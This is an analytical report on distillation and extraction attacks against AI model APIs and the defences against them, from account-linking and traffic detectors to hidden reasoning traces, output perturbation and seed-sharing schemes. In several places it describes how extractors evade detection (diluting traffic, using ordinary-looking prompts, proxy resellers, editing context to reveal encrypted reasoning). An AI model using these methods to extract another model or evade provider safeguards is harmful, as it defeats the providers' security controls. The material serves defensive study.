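Account linking means inferring from shared signals that several accounts serve one operator. Anthropic's February accusations drew on payment, timing and metadata evidence, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* also lists correlated network addresses.

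Most of these signals are weak on their own. Two accounts on the same network may belong to neighbours in a student hall, and two customers may have copied the same prompt from a tutorial. A provider can combine the signals by estimating how much more common each one is among accounts with the same operator than among unrelated accounts, then multiplying the odds of a shared operator by each of these ratios.

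For example, suppose the odds that two particular accounts share an operator start at 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose also that a shared network range is 500 times as common among accounts with the same operator, closely matched timing 200 times as common, and a shared prompt template 300 times as common (all of these numbers are invented):

1/1,000,000 × 500 × 200 × 300 = 30

The odds are now 30 to 1 in favour of a shared operator, a probability of about 97%. With only the first two signals, the odds would still be 10 to 1 against.

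This calculation assumes that the signals are independent, which they often aren't. Thirty students in a programming class may use the same campus network at the same hour with the same prompt from their teacher. All three signals have one innocent cause, so multiplying them counts that cause three times. A shared payment card is better evidence that the accounts don't belong to a class, since classmates rarely pay with the same card. But according to CNN Chile, Anthropic claims that the networks use false identities and stolen payment methods, which can give every account a different cardholder.

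Providers can also search for accounts that resemble ones they already suspect. OpenAI did this with the July campaign, using related prompt patterns to trace a larger group of 15,000 users from the first 4,000 or so, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Such a match is evidence of similar behaviour but doesn't prove that the accounts have a common owner.

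Extractors can make their accounts harder to link by using different kinds, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. A personal subscription and a cloud account leave different billing and technical records, so the provider has fewer details to match. Even when the provider links accounts correctly, it may identify only a proxy reseller that uses them to send requests for many customers.

### PRADA and SEAT

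Researchers were designing detectors for individual accounts before companies sold access to chatbots. In 2019, Mika Juuti and three colleagues published PRADA, which measures how far each query is from the most similar earlier one and raises an alarm when these distances stop following the pattern expected of natural queries. Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published SEAT in 2021. Many extraction methods send slight variations of the same image, so SEAT uses a trained model to count similar pairs among an account's queries.

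*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) points out that both detectors assume an attacker's account contains a complete extraction job and an honest account contains only legitimate queries. A reseller's mixed traffic violates this assumption.

PRADA and SEAT were originally tested on image models. PRADA detected every attack in its main test without a false alarm. SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

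Neither PRADA nor SEAT worked well when Liu and colleagues applied the original procedures to language-model queries, even though the researchers kept honest and attacking users separate. PRADA flagged 49.0% of the attackers' query streams and 51.6% of the honest ones, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users.

### A detector for mixed traffic

In June 2026 Liu and colleagues proposed a detector that tests whether a window of requests, taken as a group, differs from normal traffic. The window is normally 1,500 requests and can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. The detector doesn't need each account to be purely honest or purely extractive.

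First, an embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector scores the similarity of every pair of requests, with scores near 1 for almost identical requests and near 0 for unrelated ones. It then compares the window with a sample of past honest requests, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

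If the window is ordinary traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If all three are 0.3, for example, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If the window instead contains thousands of variations on a few programming tasks, its requests resemble each other more (0.5) and the past requests less (0.25), so the result rises to 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3. The detector repeats the comparison with 20 samples of past requests and averages the results.

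To choose a threshold, the provider compares 1,000 pairs of samples of honest traffic to measure how much that traffic varies by chance. It sets the threshold at the value that 95% of those comparisons fall below, and the detector flags any window that scores higher. The provider needs no examples of extraction, which is useful because extractors keep changing their methods.

In the tests, the detector flagged only 0.3% of honest windows, compared with the 5% one might expect from a threshold set this way. This is probably because averaging over 20 samples removes much of the random variation. With a single sample, it flagged 5.3%.

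The tests paired extraction queries from four published methods with normal queries, making 14 pairs. The extraction queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. Some of the normal queries came from real chatbot conversations about medicine, but most came from academic datasets of text such as film reviews and news articles. The academic datasets are much tidier than commercial API traffic, so the results may be optimistic.

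| Extraction requests in a window of 1,500 | Share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 75 | 5% | 59.0% |
| 150 | 10% | 93.7% |
| 375 | 25% | 100% |
| 750 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 100% |

The 0.3% in the first row is a false positive rate, the share of legitimate 1,500-request windows that the detector wrongly flags. A service with 150 million legitimate requests a day would have 100,000 such windows and about 300 false alarms. After each alarm, someone would still have to work out which of the 1,500 requests caused it.

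Another detector in the comparison caught more diluted extraction, flagging 70.5% of windows with 5% extraction. But it also flagged 14.2% of honest windows, which would produce 14,200 false alarms a day on the same service.

When extraction makes up only a small part of a window, detection depends heavily on the window's size. On five of the pairs, Liu and colleagues found that the detector caught 74.4% of windows with 5% extraction when each window held 1,500 requests, but only 1.2% when each held 100. An account that sends 20 requests and then stops doesn't provide enough data for detection on its own.

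A provider has to group accounts that seem to belong together before running the traffic detector, so that extraction makes up a larger share of each window. Running the detector on all traffic wouldn't work. If 1 request in 10,000 is extraction, a window of 1,500 requests contains an average of 0.15 extraction requests, far below the 75 that were already hard to detect.

An extractor can dilute its own traffic, but this is expensive. To keep extraction at 5% of a group's requests, it has to send 19 other requests for each useful one. An extractor that uses a proxy reseller avoids this expense, because the reseller's ordinary customers send the other requests and pay for them.

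The extractor can also choose prompts that resemble normal traffic. In one paper's test of this approach, detection fell from 84% to 70% when extraction made up 5% of the window, but stayed at 100% when it made up a tenth or more. The resulting student model's accuracy also fell, from about 76% to 67%. The paper acknowledges that a more determined attacker might do better.

The detector also depends on the past traffic being free of extraction. When 5% of the reference requests were extraction, it flagged 62.7% of windows without extraction and only 0.3% of windows with 5% extraction, because the latter matched the reference traffic. Extraction is unlikely to reach 5% of all traffic on a large service, but it could within a narrow subject such as competition mathematics, especially if a campaign runs for months before anyone notices.

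### Extraction with ordinary prompts

The October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested PRADA, SEAT and the new detector against two extraction methods. Its lead author, Shuze Liu, also led the June work. Each extraction method had 1,000 queries, divided into 20 batches of 50.

One method started with three questions and generated the rest from templates and follow-ups. The June detector and SEAT each flagged all 20 batches from this method, while PRADA flagged none. The other method used a fixed list of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. PRADA and SEAT each flagged one of its batches, and the June detector flagged none.

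The June detector may well have failed because the prompts on the fixed list looked like ordinary use, as ordinary users had written most of them. The small batches probably don't explain the failure, since in its original tests the detector caught nearly all windows of pure extraction, even with only 100 requests in each. The benchmark tested each detector on only four honest batches, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. PRADA's false positive rate of 25% represents one batch.

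Extractors can easily get real prompts from their own users' conversations or from transcripts they buy. A detector that analyzes only the text may miss requests that use them, so the provider would have to rely on payment records, timing and network data.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. This is an easier target than distillation in general.

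Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains why a company might use two stages, though it concerns an earlier system for stopping jailbreaks. A classifier that examined both sides of each conversation cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computing costs by 50%. Anthropic therefore screened every exchange with a classifier that cost less to run, and used a more accurate one only on the exchanges the first flagged. The first stage can raise more false alarms because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal.

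Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first stage flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those. The system then blocks 0.05% of honest requests, and the second classifier, which takes more compute, runs on only about 5% of traffic. The distillation classifier may also use two stages like these.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%", but doesn't specify whether that is per request or per user. CNN Chile reports that the filters may block legitimate requests in less than 0.1% of cases, so the rate appears to be per request. It also reports that Anthropic bills for blocked requests only in areas where the false positive rate is below 0.1%, which suggests that Anthropic measures areas separately and that some may have higher rates.

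The unit used for the error rate matters a lot to heavy users. If 0.1% of requests were wrongly blocked at random, a programmer who sent 1,000 requests a month would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block that month. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so most people would never be wrongly blocked, while someone whose work involves asking models to explain their reasoning might be blocked repeatedly.

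### When most flags are wrong

A low false positive rate doesn't mean that most flags are correct. If extraction is rare, even a small share of the honest requests can outnumber all the extraction requests. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is extraction, and a classifier catches 95% of extraction and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are extraction, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
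- 999,900 are not, and the classifier flags about 1,000 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,095 flags are right, or about 9%. The inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how common extraction is:

| Extraction requests | Correct flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
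| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

A provider might accept flags that are correct only 9% of the time if each one blocks a single request, because the customer can rephrase it. If the provider banned accounts on the same evidence, about ten out of eleven bans would be wrong.

Waiting for several flags before banning an account protects honest customers. If errors are independent, an honest account that sends 100 requests has roughly a 10% chance of receiving at least one false flag, but only about 1 chance in 6,000 of receiving three or more. However, an extractor can avoid a ban by sending only a few requests from each account, as in OpenAI's July campaign.

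The provider can get around this by counting flags across linked accounts. In the example, a flag is 950 times as likely on an extraction request as on an honest one (95% divided by 0.1%). The first flag therefore changes the odds of extraction from 1 in 9,999 to about 0.095, which corresponds to the 9% above. Suppose a second flag then appears on an account that the provider has reliably linked to the first:

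0.095 × 950 ≈ 90

The odds are now 90 to 1 in favour of extraction, a probability of about 99%. But this assumes that the linked accounts are doing the same kind of work and that the classifier's errors on them are independent. The second assumption fails if the accounts belong to colleagues who share a prompt template, because whatever caused the first false flag will probably cause another.

If the chance of a second false flag is 20% instead of 0.1%, the second flag multiplies the odds of extraction by only 4.75, to about 0.45, which is a probability of 31%. Fifty flags on near-identical prompts could all result from the same mistake. Evidence of another kind, such as a stolen card behind each account, would be more useful than another flag from the same classifier.

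### What companies can share

An extractor can spread its traffic across companies as well as accounts. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says extractors divide their requests between its API, third-party clouds and other AI providers. Each company then has only part of the evidence, which may not be enough for it to act on alone. For example, a cloud company may know who pays for an account, while the model's developer may recognise the prompts.

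Companies that share indicators, such as network addresses, payment details and prompt patterns, can combine this evidence and make it harder for a banned operator to start again elsewhere. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil cyber capabilities from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded its attacks, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory. A warning could have helped the other laboratory recognise the campaign sooner.

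OpenAI shares indicators with other model providers after it confirms a violation, according to OKDIARIO. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI sent its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and government information-sharing channels, and worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose activity passed through their services. Anthropic's February investigation also used reports from partners. The company wants wider cooperation among model developers and cloud platforms, according to The Tribune.

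Sharing indicators can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly flags a customer and OpenAI bans the same person because of that flag, the ban doesn't independently confirm the flag. Companies can limit this by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate and requiring evidence from their own traffic before they close an account.

Several laws limit what companies can exchange. The EU's data protection regulation treats email addresses, and often network addresses, as personal data. Preventing fraud can justify sharing them, but only as far as necessary. Conversations are more sensitive. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that carry or store communications for the public can disclose the contents, with an exception for protecting their own rights or property. How the act applies to chatbots is unsettled. Anthropic's duty to keep business customers' outputs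 confidential is another reason to share a prompt pattern instead of a full conversation.

Competition law matters because the companies are rivals. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. A warning about a particular network of stolen cards fits that description well. An agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to refuse a whole class of customers would be riskier, because a court could treat it as a boycott.

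The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies some protection from lawsuits when they share threat indicators and remove unrelated personal information. The act expired in autumn 2025, and Congress temporarily extended it about six weeks later. It excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service. The act would probably cover an extraction campaign that used stolen credentials, but it might not cover a customer who used a personal subscription in his own name to collect training data.

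## Limiting what an account can obtain

Even with good detection, a provider will have many customers it doesn't quite trust but can't justify banning. It can keep serving them but limit how much output they receive, or make that output less useful for training.

### Limits on requests, spending and features

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can use per minute, and a spending limit caps its bill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sort API customers into usage tiers with different limits. Customers generally move up as they spend more and build a payment record.

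Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. Ignoring the cost of input, a new account with a hypothetical spending limit of $100 a month could obtain 5 million tokens a month. An extractor would need 30,000 to 80,000 such accounts to obtain in one month the 150 billion to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for the February campaigns. A $10 limit would require ten times as many accounts, but it would cut off a start-up whose app became popular in its first week. Raising limits over time helps the start-up but makes old accounts more valuable to proxy resellers.

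Anthropic also imposes usage caps on persistent abusers, according to The Tribune. When a software company serves thousands of customers through one account, a cap on that account can also restrict customers who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a partial solution, introduced on 20 October. Such a company can now tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, and Anthropic can restrict that customer instead of the whole organisation. This suits honest companies, but a proxy reseller has a strong incentive not to identify its customers.

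Providers can also reserve models or features for customers they trust. On 9 November Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available, but it offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, only to organisations that pass one of its verification programmes. Customers of either model must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days unless it expressly agrees otherwise. The records help investigators, but a law firm that insists on immediate deletion can't use either model without an exemption.

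Anthropic has withdrawn some features from everyone, including one that let developers write the opening words of Claude's answer, which helped them get a particular format. Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic removed this feature starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which they see as a sign that providers consider such features relevant to security.

### Hidden reasoning traces

Providers hide reasoning traces to different degrees. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the API omits the text of the trace unless the developer requests a summary, according to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google also offer summaries. Anthropic bills the full trace as output, according to its *Extended thinking* documentation, so a developer trying to work out why an answer was wrong may pay for 10,000 tokens of reasoning and see only a one-paragraph summary.

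Hiding the trace complicates long tasks, because Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue and the API normally relies on the customer's software to send back the whole conversation with each request. Anthropic therefore gives the customer an encrypted copy of the trace. The software stores it and returns it with the next request, and Claude can then read it.

An extractor therefore has an encrypted copy of the text it wants and access to a model that can decrypt it. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* says that a user could edit the conversation before the encrypted block to get Claude to print the reasoning inside. The July campaign against OpenAI exploited a similar weakness.

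### Anthropic's restrictions on traces

Anthropic now checks that a trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error, or drops the trace if the developer has chosen that option. This prevents an extractor from placing an old trace in a new conversation designed to reveal it.

The check began with Fable 5.1 on 1 September and applied to accounts created since 31 August. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because they had the highest concentration of abuse. It later extended the check to new accounts using Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An extractor with an older account can therefore avoid it by using one of the other four models.

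Honest developers edit earlier context too. Developer documentation with the same title, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, lists common edits that now fail and how to replace them:

| What the software did | What it can do instead |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its instructions before each request, for example to update the time | Add a new instruction at the end of the conversation |
| Inserted a reminder, then deleted it before the next request | Mark the reminder as temporary and leave it in place |
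| Changed the list of available tools during a task | List all the tools at the start, then offer or withdraw them by message |
| Summarised old messages but kept recent ones with their traces | Have Anthropic's servers write the summary, or remove the traces |

Some of these replacements are still in beta. Developers who aren't ready to switch can let the API drop the affected traces, but Claude may then have to repeat its reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the output tokens they pay for. The change doesn't affect people who use Claude through Anthropic's apps, because the apps handle the traces.

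Anthropic also stops older models from reading newer models' traces. Since older models often have weaker safeguards, an extractor could otherwise take a trace from a new model and use an older one to write it out. Anthropic says the rule is stricter for Fable 5.2, whose traces only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read. If a developer uses Fable 5.2 to plan a job and Opus 5.5, which costs half as much, to carry it out, Opus will receive the written plan but not the reasoning behind it.

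On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a trace also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. Anthropic says this makes it harder for extractors to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also protects privacy, because a leaked transcript no longer exposes the reasoning inside it. The rule should also inconvenience proxy resellers, since a conversation that moves between unrelated accounts loses its earlier traces.

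Ordinary developers lose little from this rule. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform, Amazon's or Google's. If a programmer switches between a work account and a personal one during a session, the next response will be slower and use more tokens.

### Charges for blocked requests

In mid-2026 Anthropic (2026) stopped charging API customers for requests that Claude refused before producing any output. An extractor could then test many ways of asking for a reasoning trace and pay only for those that worked. On 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for three categories of refusal in which it measured few false positives, including one labelled "reasoning_extraction". The Tribune describes the charge as a measure against persistent abusers, but Anthropic's release notes do not limit it to them.

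The charge for a blocked request follows the model's normal prices, and without any output the customer presumably pays only for input. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked prompt of 2,000 tokens costs 1.6 cents and a million of them cost $16,000, which a large developer could afford. A programmer whose request contains 500,000 tokens of earlier conversation pays $4 for one mistaken block, before any discount for repeated text, which is 250 times what an extractor pays for a 2,000-token prompt.

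Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude's reasoning have cut data harvesting by 90% to 99%. The company also says the safeguards led it to turn away trillions of paid tokens, according to the French technology site KultureGeek. At Opus 5.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million if they were all input and $20 million if they were all output.

### Altering the answers

Extractors can use a model's answers as well as its traces, and a provider can't hide the answers. It can alter them, and the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends doing so for suspected collectors.

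Anthropic has already tried something similar. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, showing that the API could silently add descriptions of non-existent tools to a session. A student model trained on recordings of these sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

Jiang compared nine simple ways of altering or withholding answers. Some used another model to paraphrase the answers, some replaced a share of the answers with deliberate errors, and the rest removed the written-out working or cut off long responses. The last column of the table shows how much each measure lowered the teacher's own scores, averaged over three tests, as an estimate of the harm to legitimate users.

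| Measure | Student's maths score | Student's programming score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Average loss for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrasing | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Errors in 5% of answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
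| Errors in 15% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| Errors in 30% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing did almost nothing to protect the teacher, perhaps because a student can still learn from a correct answer in different words. The paraphrasing model also sometimes broke the teacher's code. Even when 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, the student's maths score barely changed. The small gains in programming are probably due to chance, since the difference between 91.5% and 93.9% is only four problems out of 164.

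Removing the worked steps was the only measure that hurt the student's performance much, but it also cut the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the steps from a finished solution should not change its final answer, so the procedure probably lost or garbled many of the answers as well. If so, some of the student's decline came from bad training data rather than missing steps, and the test overstates both how much hiding the reasoning while leaving the answer intact would protect against extraction and how much it would lower the teacher's score.

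More elaborate methods try to keep answers useful to people while making them bad training material. This is possible in principle because a reader may need only the conclusion, whereas a student model learns to predict every token leading to it. In defensive output generation, the provider retrains its own model, the teacher, to produce text that is harder to learn from. In trace rewriting, the teacher reasons normally and the provider rewrites the trace before the customer sees it. For example, a rewritten solution to 3x + 5 = 20 might still conclude that x = 5 but obscure the step of subtracting 5 from both sides.

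Altering only the answers sent to suspected accounts would spare most customers. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for APIs that return a numerical score for each possible answer. It adds random noise to the scores that a flagged account receives, and the amount of noise can be set to reach a chosen accuracy. Across more than thirty combinations of models and datasets, the resulting accuracy was on average within 0.6% to 1.4% of the target.

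An extractor can reduce this noise by repeating a request and averaging the scores. Averaging ten independent responses cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth but costs ten times as much. If the provider derives the noise from the prompt itself, exact repeats return the same noise, so averaging them doesn't help. But most frontier model APIs return text without full scores, so adding noise to scores has limited use against the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

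Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag accounts more aggressively because a mistaken flag no longer leads to a ban. This would worsen the problem of false flags when extraction is rare. In the earlier example where 9% of flags were right, about ten honest requests would get altered answers for every extraction request. Unlike banned customers, the people who sent those honest requests might never find out.

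### What counts as breaking a defence

Jiang tested an extractor that sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argued in June 2026 that most tests of altered outputs use this kind of extractor, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. They say that anyone claiming a defence works should specify how many requests and prompts the extractor has, and what the API lets it do.

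Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher, the model being copied, chooses tokens as it writes. The method uses a small stand-in for the student, the model trained on the teacher's output, to estimate which tokens would harm the student's learning, then makes the teacher more likely to choose them. At settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of a set of school maths problems, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%.

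Libon and colleagues gave the extractor the same 5,231 prompts as in the original test. Basic clean-up of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra requests. When the extractor made at least twice as many requests as there were prompts, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings. With one additional API feature and enough requests, it came close to full recovery at all five.

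Giving the extractor more requests seems fair, because the defence also leads honest customers to ask again when they get a bad answer. Libon and colleagues therefore suggest allowing the extractor as many requests per prompt as an honest user would need to get a correct answer. If that were 1.5 on average, an extractor with 5,231 prompts would get about 7,850 requests. With a budget set this way, the student almost fully recovered at the stronger settings.

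This is good evidence that the original test overstated the protection, although it covers only one defence, small models and one set of problems. It also leaves out the cost of the extractor's own computing and measures success by the student's accuracy. A defence that fails by this standard can still raise an extractor's costs by making it send more requests. Whether the defence is worth using then depends on whether honest customers also have to pay more.

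### Lossless anti-distillation sampling

Repeating a question helps an extractor because each answer is a new random draw. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make repeated questions from different accounts less useful without changing the quality of anyone's answers.

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. If it gives "therefore" a probability of 60% and "so" 40%, the server can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "therefore" if the number is below 0.6. The same prompt with the same sequence of random numbers produces the same answer. A starting value called a seed determines the sequence, and providers normally pick a new seed for each request.

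Under the new method, the provider sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent to each bucket. It uses these two facts to choose the seed:

seed = secret function (bucket, number of prompts this account has sent to that bucket)

Suppose 50 accounts each ask the same question, and it is each account's first geometry question. Each request has the same bucket and count, so all 50 accounts get the same answer. If one account asks the question 50 times, its count rises each time and it gets 50 independent answers. If the 50 accounts ask similar but not identical questions, they share random numbers but may get different answers.

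Diao and colleagues use "lossless" to mean that, within a single account, each answer has the same probability as it would without the defence and the answers remain independent of each other. Someone with one account therefore can't detect any difference, however many questions she asks. The provider also doesn't have to decide which customers are suspicious or which accounts belong together, so no customer is harmed by a false flag.

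The definition doesn't cover what users see when they compare answers. If two classmates use the same prompt to ask for a short story, and it is the first request in that bucket for each of them, they will get the same story.

### The guarantee

Diao and colleagues analyse how much a student model's error can differ between its training data and new data. For K accounts that each collect T answers, the usual bound on this gap is proportional to 1/√(K × T). In the simplest case, where the model produces samples without prompts, every account receives the same T samples. The extra accounts add no information, so the bound becomes proportional to 1/√T.

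An extractor with 50 accounts and 20,000 samples from each would have a million samples, but only 20,000 different ones. The bound would be about seven times (√50) as large as with a million different samples. To lower it, the extractor would have to collect more from each account, which would make the accounts easier to detect.

This result weakens as the extractor's prompts spread across more buckets. If the task touches N buckets, the main part of the bound is proportional to 1/√(N × T). With 50 accounts and 10 buckets, it is √5, or about 2.2, times as large as usual. With 50 or more buckets, the comparison no longer shows any disadvantage for the extractor. A task covering everything from tax law to poetry would probably touch far more than 50.

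The guarantee is also limited because a larger upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is larger. Diao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that bounds like the one for the simple case are close to the true rate, but their result for prompts has additional terms and no matching lower bound. The prompt result also assumes that a small change to a prompt makes a correspondingly small change to the answer, but one different word early on can lead to a completely different solution.

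### The experiments

The image experiment divided a million requests among 50 simulated accounts. The researchers scored the student with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. With the larger of two teachers, the student scored 8.50 under ordinary sampling and 29.8 when the accounts shared all their randomness and every request went to the right bucket. When the accounts shared 70% of their randomness and 70% of requests went to the right bucket, the student scored 9.20, so these weaker settings barely affected it.

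In their language experiment, Diao and colleagues used a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, to answer maths and programming questions. They had it rephrase each question nine times, making ten versions in total. In the defended condition, versions in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time.

| Student and test | Before training | After training on ordinary answers | After training on defended answers | Share of the gain kept |
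|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, school maths | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition maths | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, competition maths | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The student models kept 56% to 81% of the improvement they would have gained without the defence, so it weakened distillation but did not prevent it. For school maths, the gains under the defence are smaller in the paper's text than in its table, but the table's figures match the reported scores.

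The language test also favoured the defence. It used 7,500 buckets for each set of maths questions and 20,000 for programming, roughly one for each original question. A real provider wouldn't know an extractor's questions in advance, so its buckets would fit them less well. Shared randomness would also hinder an extractor with many different questions less than one that asks each question in ten ways.

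An extractor that worked out how the buckets operate could arrange its requests to avoid sharing seeds. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that making the buckets hard to discover does not formally guarantee security. They did not test an extractor that adapts to the defence, so their results are open to the objection that Libon and colleagues raised about antidistillation sampling.

The method appears to need little computation or storage. Existing search software can find the nearest bucket in milliseconds, and the provider only needs to store counts for the buckets that each account has used. However, researchers who evaluate a model through many accounts would see less variety in its answers than it really produces. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers approved access without shared randomness.

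## Whether the controls reduce extraction

Tests of altered answers show how one measure affects one small student model. They can't show whether all the controls together slow down a developer such as Moonshot or Alibaba. The argument that they do depends on four claims:

- Extracted data adds real capability to the student model.
- The developer needs a large volume of it.
- The controls cut the volume it gets.
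- It has no good substitute for what it loses.

If any of these assumptions is false, a provider could stop most extraction without slowing down anyone who is copying its model. For example, if a few thousand answers were enough to copy an ability, blocking 99% of a campaign that collects millions would still let enough through.

### How much extracted data contributes

The boldest claim is in a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models. Lambert says most distillation uses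 a strong model to process and refine data that a developer already has, and those requests also add to the request count.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times.

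The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's performance to original changes in the model's architecture. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry responded to the advisory by saying American developers have themselves disclosed extensive distillation from Chinese models. If true, this would show that distillation is common, but not how much Chinese models gained from it. All of these parties have a stake in the answer, since the US government is considering sanctions and Moonshot wants credit for its engineering.

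Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in February that the gains from extraction were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. A provider sees the requests, but only the student model's developer knows how the model performed before and after training on the answers.

Klein and Lambert also differ over reinforcement learning. Klein said that distillation lets a competitor extract the abilities it produces, whereas Lambert thinks the gain is limited because the student model needs to make its own attempts at tasks. They may both be partly right, because imitating a strong model can give the student a better starting point for those attempts. Anthropic also says some extractors use Claude to generate the tens of thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning needs.

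In February, Lambert thought that distillation was not a crucial factor and expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic has since attributed over 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, so his judgement about that company was based on a small part of its alleged use.

### Estimates in computing power and months

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power distillation can save. It looks at the results when DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for schools, compared with 79.8% for R1. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

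Matching the distilled models' scores by ordinary training would have taken several times as much computing power for a set of graduate-level science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more for a set of mathematics problems. Because the savings varied so much between tests, Epoch also looked for models that did well across many tests, and found weak evidence that distillation reduced the computing power needed by a factor of several. It doubts that this is enough to overcome the leading American companies' roughly tenfold advantage in computing power.

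ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* summarises an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of how much distillation shortens the American companies' lead. IFP estimates that these companies have about a 16-fold advantage in computing power, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and calculates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

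The 6.5 months that remain are close to the average lag of seven months Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models. But anything else that helps Chinese developers catch up could account for the same months, so the match is weaker support than it seems. ChinaTalk mentions stolen secrets and buying training datasets for less a few months after American companies have paid full price. IFP also had little evidence to work with and relied partly on the R1 experiments.

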